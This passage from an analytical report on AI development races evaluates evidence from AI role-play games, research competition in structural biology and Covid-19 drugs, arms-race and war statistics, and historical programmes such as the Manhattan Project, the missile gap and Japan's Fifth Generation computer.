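The facilitator has great influence over the results. In *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019), Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox describe more than 30 sessions of earlier versions of the game, with between 3 and 70 participants. In the least structured sessions, the outcome of an action depended heavily on the facilitator's beliefs about how the world works. The later rules leave less to the facilitator, who still decides whether a government can take over a company and how safe an advanced AI is.

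Some of the recurring outcomes also follow partly from the rules:

- The designers arranged for companies to race ahead and cause problems unless governments acted early. The finding that governments lag behind is therefore less of a discovery than it seems.
- An American team that tries to nationalise a company has to pass additional checks that represent Congress or the courts. It is then no surprise that nationalisation is easier for China.
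- After a treaty, the facilitator may ask each team privately whether it will comply or cheat. This reminds every team that cheating is possible.
- The United States holds elections every two turns, and they often disrupt its agreements.

The designers also made technology advance faster than they expected, partly to surprise the players. They now say this pace proved more accurate than their real estimates. But a government with less time between crises has fewer chances to learn, so the faster pace could produce some of the panic at the end of a game.

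Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge these problems and also that their evidence consists of recollections. The three facilitators helped design the game, ran it and wrote up what they remembered. They had completed written reports for only 17 of the 43 games. Most of the findings are therefore reported as "often" or "usually" instead of as counts, and it is impossible to calculate how much more often close races ended in attacks than uneven ones. The study also leaves out games from 2023 onwards that used a new chart of possible policies, although such a chart might have helped the government teams that struggled to think of effective rules.

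The players' portrayals need similar caution. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that teams playing China were at least as careful about safety as those playing the United States, and more consistent. But 34 of the games took place in Europe or the United States, one in Singapore and eight online, and most players came from Europe and America. Their play may reflect how Western specialists imagine the Chinese government, or how they would like it to behave.

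Some evidence suggests that role play can predict real decisions. Avin and colleagues cite research by Kesten Green, Andreas Graefe and Scott Armstrong, who asked people to forecast decisions in conflicts. Experts and novices both did badly when they only imagined themselves in other people's roles. Groups that acted out the roles and responded to one another were much more accurate. The researchers could compare these forecasts with known outcomes, which nobody can yet do for a race to superintelligence.

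Games like this are most useful to governments and companies for finding moves they have overlooked, such as the theft of a model just before the end. To learn what causes an attack, researchers would have to play the same scenario many times, changing one rule in some of the games. For example, the facilitators came to believe that a good outcome often requires a guarantee that each side will keep its independence whoever wins. They could test this by giving half of the groups such a guarantee at the start and comparing how many runners-up attack in each half.

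## Statistics from scientific races and arms races

Scientists competing for a discovery and states building up weapons have much more at stake than people playing a game, and they have left records that researchers can count. But nobody assigned them to races at random. An important discovery attracts rivals and may also be harder to make, and hostility may lead two states both to arm and to fight. Most of the disagreement over these statistics is about how well researchers have separated the effects of a race from the effects of whatever caused it.

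### Contested work in structural biology

In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied biologists who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. A team grows a crystal of the protein, fires X-rays at it and fits a model to the resulting pattern. Journals require the team to deposit the model in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that scores every structure by the same technical standards. Hill and Stein used 20,434 structures, each the first of its protein in the archive.

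They combined three scores into an index of quality: how fine the detail in the X-ray data is, how well the model fits the tenth of the data that the team set aside, and how many parts of the protein bend at implausible angles. They measured speed as the time from the X-ray exposure to the deposit. This leaves out the time spent growing the crystal, which can be the longest step.

Competition was harder to measure. Hill and Stein could be sure of a race only if a second team had deposited the same or a nearly identical protein before the archive released the first team's structure. About 8 per cent of the structures from ordinary laboratories met this test, but many more researchers may have worried about a rival. Hill and Stein therefore also estimated each protein's potential (how often other scientists would cite it) from facts known beforehand, such as its species and the number of earlier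 papers about it. Races occurred for about 10 per cent of proteins at the 90th percentile of potential and 6 per cent of those at the 10th.

The table gives four estimates of the effects of competition. A drop of 0.4 standard deviations would move an average structure to about the 34th percentile.

| Comparison | Time | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| High-potential proteins with low-potential ones | 2.5 months shorter | 0.7 standard deviations lower |
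| The same, after subtracting the trend among less competitive teams | Over 4 months shorter | 0.4 standard deviations lower |
| Human proteins with those of other species | About 2 months shorter | 0.2 standard deviations lower |
| Survey: a rival very likely, rather than very unlikely | 11 months instead of 17 | 3.4% lower on an index of planned checks |

Allowing for protein size, which strongly predicts quality, reduced the quality gap in the first row by only a tenth. This suggests that the gap doesn't exist only because valuable proteins are harder to work with. The gap also appeared when Hill and Stein compared different proteins solved by the same researcher, so it wasn't just a result of careless researchers choosing popular topics.

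The second row, Hill and Stein's preferred estimate, uses publicly funded "structural genomics" groups as a comparison. These groups aim to cover as many kinds of protein as possible and publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures, so they have less reason to fear being second. Their work on low-potential proteins was similar in quality to that of ordinary laboratories. As potential rose, quality fell in both groups, but more steeply in the ordinary laboratories. The ordinary laboratories also worked faster as potential rose, while the public groups took slightly longer. Hill and Stein attribute the difference between the two trends to competition. This difference underestimates the effect of competition if the public groups felt some competitive pressure too.

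The third row is less convincing. Projects on human proteins are only 3.3 percentage points more likely to end in a recorded race. Taken literally, the estimate implies that going from no chance of a race to a certain one would shorten a project by more than five years, although the average project takes less than two. Hill and Stein warn against such an extreme comparison. The result suggests that recorded races are a poor measure of the competition researchers feel.

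In the survey, Hill and Stein randomly told 309 structural biologists that a rival was either very likely or very unlikely. They also asked 8,237 researchers across ten fields the same question. Competition shortened the time researchers expected to take in every field and reduced the checks they planned in most. Fewer than one in ten of those contacted replied, and their answers were hypothetical. Respondents may have been reluctant to admit to cutting corners, which could explain why the time fell by a third but the checks hardly fell at all.

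Scientists rush even though the penalty for losing a race is fairly modest. Hill and Stein found in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2025) that a team that loses gets 21 per cent fewer citations. In their 2023 draft, they estimated that losing makes a team only 2.6 per cent less likely to publish, and described the contests as "not winner-take-all". An AI developer that believes second place is worthless has a stronger motive to rush, but these figures don't show how much faster or more careless it would be.

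### What the rush cost

Later teams recovered about three quarters of the lost quality by solving the same proteins again. This took a lot of extra work because a better structure usually requires a new crystal. Hill and Stein give the example of a biologist who could produce a good structure in a year but rushes out a poor one in six months. A second team then takes a year to produce the good one, so the two spend 18 months on what the first could have done in 12. On average, the best version of a protein appeared 4.1 years after the first. The delay matters to drug designers, who generally need a resolution of 2.5 angstroms or better (an angstrom is a ten-billionth of a metre). About 35 per cent of the ordinary laboratories' first structures did not meet that standard.

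Hill and Stein counted between 18,963 and 54,816 repeated structures, depending on how strictly they defined a repeat. At $120,000 each, these cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion. Other estimates of the cost per structure widen the range to between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion. The Human Genome Project, for comparison, cost about $3 billion.

The higher figures include repeats that did not improve on the original. Even the lower ones rest on the assumption that nobody would have improved these structures without a race, and none includes the benefit of having the first version months earlier. Hill and Stein do not conclude that science has too much competition.

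The researchers expect similar effects in fields where scientists agree on which projects are valuable, where coming second is costly, and where quality comes from steady work instead of lucky breakthroughs. Testing an AI model before release fits this description quite well, since testers with more weeks usually find more faults. The search for a new training method fits it less well. The study's repair costs are its least useful part for AI, because updating a mediocre chatbot is much easier than growing another crystal, and no later version would undo a disaster.

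Structural biologists once had a way to avoid these races. When a team announced that it had grown crystals of a protein, other teams usually let it finish the work alone. This made sense because growing the crystals was the uncertain part, and a second team added little after that. The custom broke down as the field grew and unsolved proteins became scarcer, and biologists now keep their projects secret. AI developers would have trouble copying the custom because they have no comparable point at which everyone agrees that the uncertain part is over.

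### Vaccines and treatments for Covid-19

Bryan and colleagues theorised that a larger prize attracts more competitors, which shifts research towards quicker but less valuable projects. They tested this on 347 drug projects from the first six months of the Covid-19 pandemic, before governments began paying heavily for vaccines. The slower but more valuable choices were developing a vaccine instead of a treatment, and developing a new compound instead of repurposing an existing drug.

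Vaccines made up 46 per cent of the projects that firms started before 11 March 2020, when the World Health Organization declared a pandemic, and 19 per cent of those they started afterwards. The share of new compounds fell from 64 to 47 per cent. Firms kept starting vaccine projects at about the same rate but started far more of other kinds of project. In an earlier version of the study, *Crises and the Direction of Innovation*, Bryan, Lemus and Marshall (2020) also noted that firms relied more on treatments and repurposed drugs for Covid-19 than they had for H1N1 influenza, Ebola or Zika.

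These counts do not prove that competition caused the shift. The later firms had less experience, and many may have been unable to develop a vaccine. Among firms that had worked on both vaccines and drugs for infectious diseases, the share choosing a vaccine still fell from 76 to 51 per cent, but that analysis covers only 80 projects and its result is only weakly significant. Another possible explanation is that the firms keenest to make a vaccine started first.

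Bryan and colleagues used a model to estimate the size of the distortion. Many firms had chosen vaccines despite the competition, so the researchers inferred that firms thought a vaccine was worth about 41 times as much as a treatment, with a wide margin of error. Bryan and colleagues then calculated how many of the same 347 projects would have been vaccines under other conditions.

| Condition | Vaccine projects |
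|---|---|
| What firms actually did | 81 |
| Inventors receive the full value of their invention to society | 134 |
| The same, but early firms expect the heavy competition that came later | 108 |
| The same, but later firms expect only light competition | 166 |
| A planner assigns every firm to maximise the benefit to society | 140 |

The headline result is that a planner would have put 140 firms on vaccines instead of 81, or 74 per cent more. Most of this gap arises because the model assumes that an invention is worth 2.7 times as much to society as to its inventor, a figure taken from older research. If inventors received the full value, 134 firms would choose vaccines. Racing accounts for the remaining six, or about a tenth of the gap. If society gained no more than the inventor did, the planner and the market would differ by less than one firm. For new compounds, the planner would have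 added 28 firms, or 17 per cent, and racing explains about a third of that difference.

Firms' expectations of their rivals mattered more. If the early firms had known how crowded the field would become, the model implies that 26 fewer would have worked on vaccines, even with full payment. This supports the earlier worry that talking up an AI race could push developers towards quick methods.

The baseline model assumes that a vaccine would be worthless once somebody had found a treatment, and vice versa. The results are similar if the second invention keeps half its value. The model takes its development times from earlier diseases. Still, a version in which firms ignored their rivals fitted the data worse, with a mean squared error 2.6 times as large, so firms seem to have taken competition into account.

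The numbers come from one industry in an emergency and should not be applied to AI. The distinction between the two causes is more useful. If AI developers neglect slow but valuable research mainly because the public would get most of the benefit, ending the race would not make them do much more of it, but paying for that research directly might. In the model, subsidising the cost of starting a vaccine project corrected the mix of projects for little more than a third of what a large enough prize would have cost.

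### Whether arms races end in war

In 1979 the political scientist Michael Wallace published a comparison of 99 serious disputes between major powers. Of the 28 that followed an arms race, 23 led to war, compared with 3 of the other 71. He concluded that arms races were at least an important early warning of war, and he related this to the current debate about SALT II, a treaty to limit American and Soviet nuclear weapons.

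To identify an arms race, Wallace estimated how fast each side was building up its arms before the dispute and multiplied the two rates. The product was supposed to be high only if both sides were arming quickly, but a build-up of 20 per cent a year against one of 5 per cent gives the same product as two build-ups of 10 per cent. Critics therefore suspected that he had counted some one-sided build-ups as arms races. He never published his scores, and Paul Diehl could not reproduce them.

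The world wars were another problem because Wallace counted each pair of opposing states separately, even if one of them joined a war already under way, as the Soviet Union did against Japan in 1945. A war with four states on one side and three on the other could produce 12 cases. If all seven states had been arming, that single war would look like 12 confirmations of the theory.

Diehl repeated the test in 1983 with his own measure and a revised list of 86 disputes. Three of the 12 disputes that followed an arms race (25 per cent) ended in war, compared with 10 of the other 74 (14 per cent). If arms races made no difference, a gap this large would appear by chance about three times in ten. Diehl saw no real relationship, but with only 13 wars he could easily have missed a moderate effect.

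Susan Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, tried to settle whether arms races make disputes more likely to end in war by combining different measures of arms races with different lists of disputes. The link with war was positive and statistically significant in every combination, and removing the contested pairs from the world wars made little difference. In one test, which applied Diehl's measure to 257 disputes involving major powers, the odds of war (disputes that ended in war divided by those that did not) were about four times as high after an arms race as without one. They were about 100 times as high in Wallace's data and about twice as high in Diehl's.

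Arms races make war more likely, but even in Sample's data, fewer than half of the disputes that followed one ended in war. More than half of the wars had no preceding arms race.

### When hostility explains both

Even a firm statistical link between arms races and wars would not show that arms races cause wars. In *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, a reply to Sample, Crescenzi and Diehl (1998) argued that researchers should find out whether the link is direct, indirect or spurious. It would be indirect if, for example, an arms race strengthened politicians who favoured confrontation. It would be spurious if something else caused both the arming and the war.

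Arms races and wars can be correlated even if arming does not cause war, because hostility can lead to both. Suppose, with invented figures, that there are 100 hostile pairs of states, of which 60 have an arms race, and 100 friendly pairs, of which 10 do. Hostile pairs go to war 30 per cent of the time and friendly pairs 2 per cent, whether or not they arm. Among the 70 pairs with an arms race, 26 per cent will go to war, compared with 11 per cent of the others. Arming appears to more than double the risk of war even though it has no effect. Causation may also run the other way, since states that expect a war may arm to prepare for it.

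Wallace, Diehl and Sample looked only at states that already had a dispute, which could hide a deterrent effect. If an arms race had frightened two states into avoiding disputes altogether, that case would be missing from their data.

Douglas Gibler, Toby Rider and Marc Hutchison addressed part of this problem in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles* (2005). They began with pairs of states that historians regarded as rivals, whether or not the states were in a dispute, and compared periods with and without an arms race. Disputes and wars were more likely in the periods with an arms race. Since all the pairs were rivals, rivalry alone cannot explain the difference. But rivals are more hostile in some years than in others, and they may arm in the years when they are most likely to fight anyway.

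These studies measured military spending and numbers of troops, whereas companies do much of the spending on AI and sell most of what they build to civilians. The figure of four times the odds is therefore of little use in judging a race to build a better chatbot. It is more relevant to the armed forces' use of AI, since a rapid military build-up by the United States and China would be a bad sign in a dispute over Taiwan whatever its cause. But limiting the build-up would reduce the danger only if arming contributes to it, and the evidence for that is weaker than the evidence that the two are linked.

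### Attacks on nuclear programmes

The closest statistical evidence on preventive attack comes from nuclear weapons programmes. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps, 2010) collects cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a country that did not yet have the bomb. The best-known attack is Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981. The United States considered striking China's programme in the early 1960s but did not, and China tested its first bomb in 1964.

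A state was more likely to attack a country building the bomb, or to consider it, if the two had fought before, if the country building the bomb was highly autocratic, or if their foreign policy interests were far apart. All three are signs that the attacker felt threatened, which suggests that a state's fear of a new weapon depends heavily on who is building it. As with the work on arms races, it is hard to establish causation here, because states with these characteristics are more likely to fight over other things too. The study also counts attacks that leaders considered but rejected, so it is better evidence about when states are tempted to attack than about when they do.

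American leaders would find all three conditions in a Chinese project to build superintelligence, while Chinese leaders would find two in an American one. The two countries fought in Korea and disagree on many issues. But Fuhrmann and Kreps studied targets without nuclear weapons, and both the United States and China have them. A better parallel may be the Soviet Union's threats against China's nuclear sites in 1969, five years after China's first test. Soviet officials asked how Washington would react to an attack, but never carried one out.

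## Past programmes that were premature or aimed at the wrong target

Statistics on arms races seldom show what each side believed about the other, but for some older programmes historians can now read files that were secret at the time and compare what officials believed with what was true. In the 1940s and 1950s, American officials spent heavily to beat rivals who were further behind than the Americans thought. Several governments made a different mistake in the 1980s, when they spent heavily to match a rival whose technical approach turned out to be poor.

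### The atomic bomb and the German programme

The Manhattan Project began as a race against Germany. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago, warned that Germany might drop atomic bombs on the United States in 1943, a year before American ones would be ready. Compton had no intelligence about the German work. He assumed that German physicists knew what the Americans knew and might have started earlier.

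He was right about what the Germans knew, but they had concluded that a bomb would take an immense effort that they could not manage in wartime, and that nobody else was likely to succeed soon either. By the end of 1942, according to the American Nuclear Museum, they had decided that a bomb project would probably fail, and they never turned their research into an industrial programme. They gave up on the bomb at about the time the Americans, afraid of losing, moved from research to production.

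By the end of 1943, British intelligence officers had concluded that the German atomic bomb programme was making no real progress. They had an informant at a German scientific publisher, they could easily account for the movements of the leading physicist, Werner Heisenberg, and they saw no sign of the factories that a bomb would need. General Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that a German bomb was unlikely, but that he could not consider the matter closed while any evidence pointed the other way. In February the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, told congressmen that the country was "probably in a race with the enemy", but by June he was describing the race in the past tense.

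In November 1944 the Alsos mission, a team of soldiers and scientists who searched captured territory for German research, found papers in Strasbourg that its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, later called "irrefutable documentary evidence" that Germany had no atomic weapons (quoted in the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*). He noted that the discovery came eight months before the first American test. He was less certain at the time, and Groves seems to have kept some doubts until the Allies seized the German laboratories in spring 1945.

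The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion. Its workforce peaked at around 125,000 in mid-1944, half a year after the British had reached their conclusion. Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to leave the Los Alamos laboratory because it had become clear that Germany was not building a bomb.

The others went on partly because Groves had set a standard of proof that almost nothing short of a German surrender could meet, and partly because the purpose had changed. Scientists who had wanted a bomb to deter Hitler were now building one for use against Japan, which had no atomic weapons. Vannevar Bush, the government's chief scientific organiser, had told President Roosevelt in June 1943 that the programme's emphasis would shift if Japan were the target.

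It is hard to call the start premature, since in 1942 the two countries were in similar positions and the Americans had good reason to worry. Whether the project later became misdirected depends on what one thinks of using the bomb against Japan, which many in Washington considered a sufficient reason to finish it. (The section on the value of being first covers what the United States gained from its monopoly after 1945.)

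### The nuclear-powered bomber

A bomber powered by a nuclear reactor could, in principle, stay in the air for days and reach any target without refuelling, but the reactor was heavy and the shielding to protect the crew was heavier still. American work began in 1946. According to the chronology in *Giving Wings To The Atom*, a 1948 study based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology gave the sponsors an early forecast that such an aircraft was feasible but would take 15 to 20 years and $2 billion.

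The Air Force, the Atomic Energy Commission and the Navy spent $1,040 million on developing nuclear-powered aircraft before the programme ended in 1961. GAO's *Review of the Manned Aircraft Nuclear Propulsion Program*, an audit for Congress, attributes $14 million of this to the Navy and divides the rest almost equally between the other two. Smithsonian Magazine's *The World Wasn't Ready for Nuclear-Powered Bombers* (2025) puts the total at about $12 billion in today's money. Engineers ran jet engines on reactor heat on the ground, and between 1955 and 1957 the Air Force made 47 flights to test shielding, using a modified bomber that carried a small reactor but was not powered by it. No aircraft ever flew on nuclear power, and nobody built a prototype.

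Fear of a Soviet nuclear-powered bomber became important after October 1957, when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Garthoff (2016), in *Swallow and Caspian Sea*, traces the subject through American intelligence agencies' joint secret estimates. In November 1957 the analysts had "no positive evidence" of a specific Soviet programme but thought one probably existed. Over the next six years, Air Force intelligence dissented from most of the estimates on the subject, usually alone and always because it expected a Soviet aircraft sooner.

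On 1 December 1958 the trade magazine Aviation Week reported that the Soviet Union was already flying a nuclear-powered bomber near Moscow. Its editorial (Aviation Week, 1958) called the news "a sickening shock" to the Americans who had worked on their own version. The New Zealand Press Association's *Atom-Powered Bomber* reported that Denis Chavez, a Senate subcommittee chairman, promptly said President Eisenhower could have all the money he wanted to build one. Time's *Armed Forces Slow Bird* reported that the Pentagon was more sceptical, and put American spending on such a bomber at about $100 million a year.

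Nine days later Eisenhower said that there was "absolutely no intelligence" to support the report. General Electric was one of the programme's main contractors, and John Darley, an employee in its nuclear aircraft department, still sent Eisenhower some 40 pages arguing that his staff had misinformed him. Ingenium's *Fakes that pay off* notes that Darley claimed to write only as a concerned citizen.

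The aircraft in the article was the Bounder, a bomber that had ordinary engines and had not yet flown. Aviation Week's later retrospective, *1958*, describes the magazine's report as a hoax. Garthoff thinks somebody invented most of it to win support for the American programme. But the magazine may not have invented it, since a month earlier General Electric staff had given officials a secret briefing that also covered Soviet nuclear aircraft.

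The Soviet Union did have a programme, and the American one had encouraged it. Soviet intelligence learned of a shielding test in December 1955 and mistook it for a large step towards a nuclear-powered bomber, which gave Soviet scientists a reason to press ahead with their own. In the summer of 1961 they flew a modified bomber, nicknamed the Swallow, carrying a reactor that did not power it. The shielding problem proved too great, and Soviet leaders cancelled the work. Each side had treated the other's programme as a reason to continue, although neither was close to a useful aircraft.

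Well before the programme ended, American officials could have seen how little they knew. In July 1959 John McCone, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, told Congress that any date for a Soviet flight was "purely a matter of conjecture". The National Security Council had already tried to cancel the American programme in 1958, but the programme's supporters in the Air Force, the commission and Congress blocked this amid the alarm after Sputnik. Eisenhower made cuts in 1959 and 1960 and left the final decision to his successor, President Kennedy, who ended the programme in March 1961.

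The reprieve of 1958 cost at most about $300 million, at $100 million a year, which was less than a third of the total. The programme had run for 11 years before the Soviet rumours mattered, so the race better explains why it lasted so long than why it began. Bad management also played a part. GAO found that the programme's aims kept switching between research and a weapon, and that the government had spent about $17 million on facilities that engineers hardly used.

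The race changed what the sponsors wanted. According to a history from Idaho National Laboratory, where much of the testing took place, members of Congress's atomic energy committee knew that the aircraft promised for 1963 would be slow and unfit for combat, but they saw great psychological value in flying it before the Soviets flew one. An air force that only wanted a better bomber would not have paid for such an aircraft, so this part of the programme was misdirected.

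Garthoff also found that American estimates of the Soviet aircraft tracked the prospects of the American programme more closely than they tracked evidence from the Soviet Union. While the American programme was justified by a Soviet rival, analysts were reluctant to say that there wasn't one.

### The missile gap

The Soviet Union announced its first successful test of an intercontinental missile in August 1957, and Nikita Khrushchev soon boasted of mass production. Many Americans came to believe that the Soviets were building such missiles much faster than the United States. American analysts could see Soviet test flights but almost nothing of the factories or launch sites. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 2011), an internal CIA history, describes how the analysts based their forecast on what Soviet factories might be able to produce, assuming one factory for the low end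 of the range and two for the high end. The table compares the estimate that the intelligence agencies approved in February 1960 with the number of launchers the Soviet Union turned out to have.

| Middle of | Joint estimate | Air Force estimate | Actual launchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 35 | 35 | 4 |
| 1961 | 140–200 | 185 | 4 |
| 1962 | 250–350 | 385 | 38 |
| 1963 | 350–450 | 640 | 91 |

The joint estimate for 1961 was between 35 and 50 times too high. The analysts had reasonably but wrongly assumed that the Soviet Union would deploy the missile it was testing. That missile needed an enormous launch site, and its fuel could not stay in the tanks for long. In about 1958, Soviet leaders apparently decided to build only a few and wait for a better model, though Khrushchev pretended that they had not waited.

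The United States deployed its first-generation intercontinental missiles prematurely. It deployed Atlas from 1959 and the similar Titan I soon afterwards, but had retired them all by the end of 1965 because the solid-fuelled Minuteman was cheaper to maintain and quicker to launch. A few years of protection from Atlas might have been worth the money if the feared missile gap with the Soviet Union had been real, but it was not.

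Some evidence against a missile gap was available early. A panel of experts had expected the Soviets to carry out 20 to 30 tests between November 1958 and July 1959, but when it met in August it learned of only 15 and concluded that the programme was moving at a "deliberate" pace. By April 1960 a working group had examined about 95 suspected launch locations and could confirm only the test range. CIA analysts calculated that a force of 500 missiles would require up to 500,000 construction workers, but found no trace of such an effort.

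However, the American U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union, and Air Force officers argued that the missiles were in the areas not photographed. Better photographs might have settled the argument sooner, but Eisenhower had stopped the flights for 16 months for diplomatic reasons. The U-2 that the Soviets shot down on 1 May 1960 was on its way to photograph two real launch sites.

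The first successful spy satellite, in August 1960, brought back more usable pictures than all 24 U-2 flights over the Soviet Union. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, told them that the missile gap was a hoax. That September US intelligence agencies cut their estimate of current Soviet strength to between 10 and 25 launchers (*Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, 1961, since published by the State Department), though the Air Force still thought there were about 50. The agencies now predicted 75 to 125 launchers for mid-1963, and the actual number was 91.

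An official could therefore have known in early 1960 that the evidence for a gap was thin, but could not have known until 1961 that there was no gap. The Soviet Union was also a real threat to American allies. The same document puts the number of Soviet launchers for shorter-range missiles at 250 to 300, most of them within reach of Europe, and the new evidence supported that figure.

The weak evidence left room for self-interest to shape the estimates. Bird and Bird point out in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* that the highest estimates came from the Air Force, the service most likely to benefit from a large Soviet force. In August 1960 it predicted 700 Soviet missiles by mid-1963, while the Army and the Navy, which competed with it for money, predicted 200. Opposition politicians used leaked figures against Eisenhower. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) argues that the estimates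 contributed to the scare but that the shock of the early Soviet successes caused it. The CIA was defending its own record, but it is probably right that Sputnik would have alarmed the public whatever the secret estimates had been.

The cost of the mistake can't be reduced to a single figure, because the government started or accelerated about a dozen programmes for attacking the Soviet Union at the same time, by Bird and Bird's count, and would have wanted some of them anyway. Bird and Bird also judge that the United States was ahead in missiles by 1961, and probably as early as 1959. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, told reporters in February 1961 that there was no gap in the Soviets' favour, yet the United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. In 1967 McNamara said that he had needed to hedge against a possible Soviet build-up, and that the country would not have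 needed so large an arsenal if it had had better information about Soviet plans.

### The Fifth Generation computer

In the nuclear and missile races, the Americans misjudged how far their rivals had got. Japan's Fifth Generation project was no secret, but Western governments misjudged how large it was and whether its approach would work.

The Japanese government started the Fifth Generation project in 1982 to develop computers that could reason. The computers would use many processors at once and run programs written as statements of formal logic. Japanese firms had recently overtaken Western ones in several industries, and many Americans feared that computing would be next. An American paper of the time, available from the Nautilus Institute (2012), describes "almost unanimous agreement" that the United States had to keep its technical lead for national security. According to the *Report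 on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, European officials who attended the project's opening conference came away thinking Japan had a fundamentally better way of organising industrial research and might become the world leader in computer products.

Several large programmes followed within three years. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) began its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983 and planned to spend $1 billion on it over ten years. American companies formed a joint research venture, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation. Britain began the Alvey programme, with £350 million over five years, and the European Community began ESPRIT. *Project START*, an article in a computing journal, treats the joint venture and the two European programmes as answers to "Japan's challenge".

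Japan's project was much smaller than the programmes launched in response to it. Japan spent just under ¥57 billion, or about $320 million, according to Akarinohon's *Fifth Generation Computer*. A press report from the project's end, reproduced by San José State University, gives $400 million. Even the higher figure averages about $40 million a year, when IBM alone was spending more than $1 billion a year on research and development. DARPA's plan alone was at least two and a half times as large as Japan's.

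The project's technical approach mostly failed. Ordinary processors improved so quickly that general-purpose computers could do the same work more cheaply than specialised logic machines. The main advances in AI later came from systems that learn from data, not from systems that reason with hand-written rules. According to the press report, the project had missed many of its goals and had not produced the technology that Japan's computer industry wanted. The government offered the software free to anyone, including foreigners.

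DARPA had made a similar but broader bet on rule-based systems. It wanted a self-driving vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help the Navy manage battles, and it also paid for general work on chips and parallel computing. By 1987 the market for specialised AI computers had collapsed and DARPA was cutting its spending on AI. The initiative might have been much the same without Japan, because some of DARPA's managers had already wanted a large computing programme and the Japanese threat helped them sell it to Congress.

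Western governments could not have been sure in 1982 that the approach would fail, but they could have compared the budgets, and they could have learned a good deal by waiting. In Akcigit and Liu's model, firms waste years on dead ends because their rivals keep failures secret, whereas Japanese researchers published their work and invited foreigners to visit. A government would have learned most of what it needed to know by paying a few dozen specialists to follow the project for five years. If the approach had worked, that government would have been several years behind, although a published method is quicker to copy than a secret one.

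### HMS Dreadnought

Britain weakened its own lead in the naval race before 1914 by building a better battleship. HMS Dreadnought, which entered service in December 1906, carried ten heavy guns, compared with four on most earlier battleships, and its steam turbines made it about three knots faster. It could outrun and outshoot any older battleship, including Britain's own, and Britain had about twice as many of those as Germany.

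Suppose, in round numbers, that Britain had 40 of the older ships and Germany 20. Germany would need 20 more to catch up. If only the new type counted, Britain would have one and Germany none, so Germany would need just one. Older ships kept some value, so the real gap was somewhere in between. But the German navy now had a realistic chance of competing. It redesigned its next battleships, began building four of the new kind in 1907, and soon increased the pace.

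Britain may still have been right to build the new type of battleship first. The US Congress had approved two battleships with a similar arrangement of guns in 1905, and Japan had begun one the same year. If there was a 90 per cent chance that another navy would soon have made the old ships obsolete, Britain gave up only a tenth of the old ships' expected remaining advantage by acting first, and it gained a head start with the new type. Germany also had to spend years widening the Kiel Canal so that larger ships could pass through. By 1914 Britain had roughly three of the new battleships for every two of Germany's.

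In 1909 Britain had a scare similar to the missile gap. Ministers feared that Germany was secretly building dreadnoughts ahead of schedule and agreed to order eight in a single year, but the secret ships turned out not to exist.

An AI company that finds a much cheaper way to train models will face the same choice as the British admirals. The method would help the company, but if rivals copied it, the company's larger stock of chips would be less of an advantage.

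### Useful by-products

Failed programmes often leave something useful behind. The Atomic Energy Commission told GAO that research for the nuclear aircraft, especially on shielding and heat-resistant materials, was "undoubtedly of great value" to the space programme. GAO wrote more cautiously that the benefits would depend on how people used the technology. The missile gap gave the United States a strong reason to develop spy satellites, which later made it possible to verify arms control treaties. Bird and Bird also cite the new science and engineering courses and financial help for students that followed Sputnik.

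The *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project* partly credits the project with changing how European governments fund research. Companies and universities in different European countries had hardly worked together before 1982, but joint early-stage research then became the usual method. In the United States, a planning program that grew out of DARPA's AI research helped the armed forces organise transport during the Gulf crisis of 1990 and 1991. DARPA officials later claimed that the savings had repaid all the agency's spending on AI.

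By-products justify a programme only if its sponsors could not have got them more cheaply. If a fifth of the money for the nuclear aircraft went into research that proved useful elsewhere, the sponsors paid five times what that research would have cost on its own. But Congress might not have funded the research without the aircraft.

### Races that reached their goal

The Manhattan Project produced a working bomb, and the Apollo programme, which cost about $25 billion, landed men on the Moon in 1969, as President Kennedy had promised. This time there was a real rival, the Soviet Union, but it was well behind by the end. The giant rocket for its Moon landing failed in all four test flights between 1969 and 1972.

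Apollo was a technical success, but it was misdirected in the sense defined earlier, because its sponsor would not have chosen the goal without the race. In November 1962 Kennedy told the head of NASA that he was "not that interested in space" and that the United States was spending so much in order to beat the Soviet Union. A misdirected programme can still be worth having, and Apollo brought the United States a great deal of the prestige Kennedy wanted.

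Apollo and the Manhattan Project had clear end points, unlike the efforts to build reasoning computers or AGI. But today's AI developers have years of evidence that larger models perform better, while the Japanese researchers of 1982 had little evidence that logic machines would perform better.

### Insurance against a rival who may not exist

A programme can be a sensible precaution even if the fear behind it turns out to be false, just as fire insurance can be worth buying even if the house never burns down. Suppose a rival has a probability *r* of succeeding, a country would lose *L* if it did, and the country's own programme would prevent a fraction *k* of that loss. A programme with no other benefits is then worth its cost *C* if *rkL* is greater than *C*.

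For the Manhattan Project, *C* was about $2 billion. Suppose a German bomb would have cost the United States another $30 billion, a tenth of the roughly $300 billion it spent on the war, and an American bomb would have halved this loss by deterring Germany from using its own. The project was then worth starting if the chance of a German bomb was above 13 per cent. In 1942 most of the physicists would have put the chance higher.

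The same calculation can justify continuing after the fear has faded. If three quarters of the money is already spent, only the remaining $500 million counts, and the threshold drops to about 3 per cent. Groves could therefore have been right to carry on in early 1944, even if he agreed with the British that a German bomb was unlikely. By the end of that year, the chance was probably below 3 per cent.

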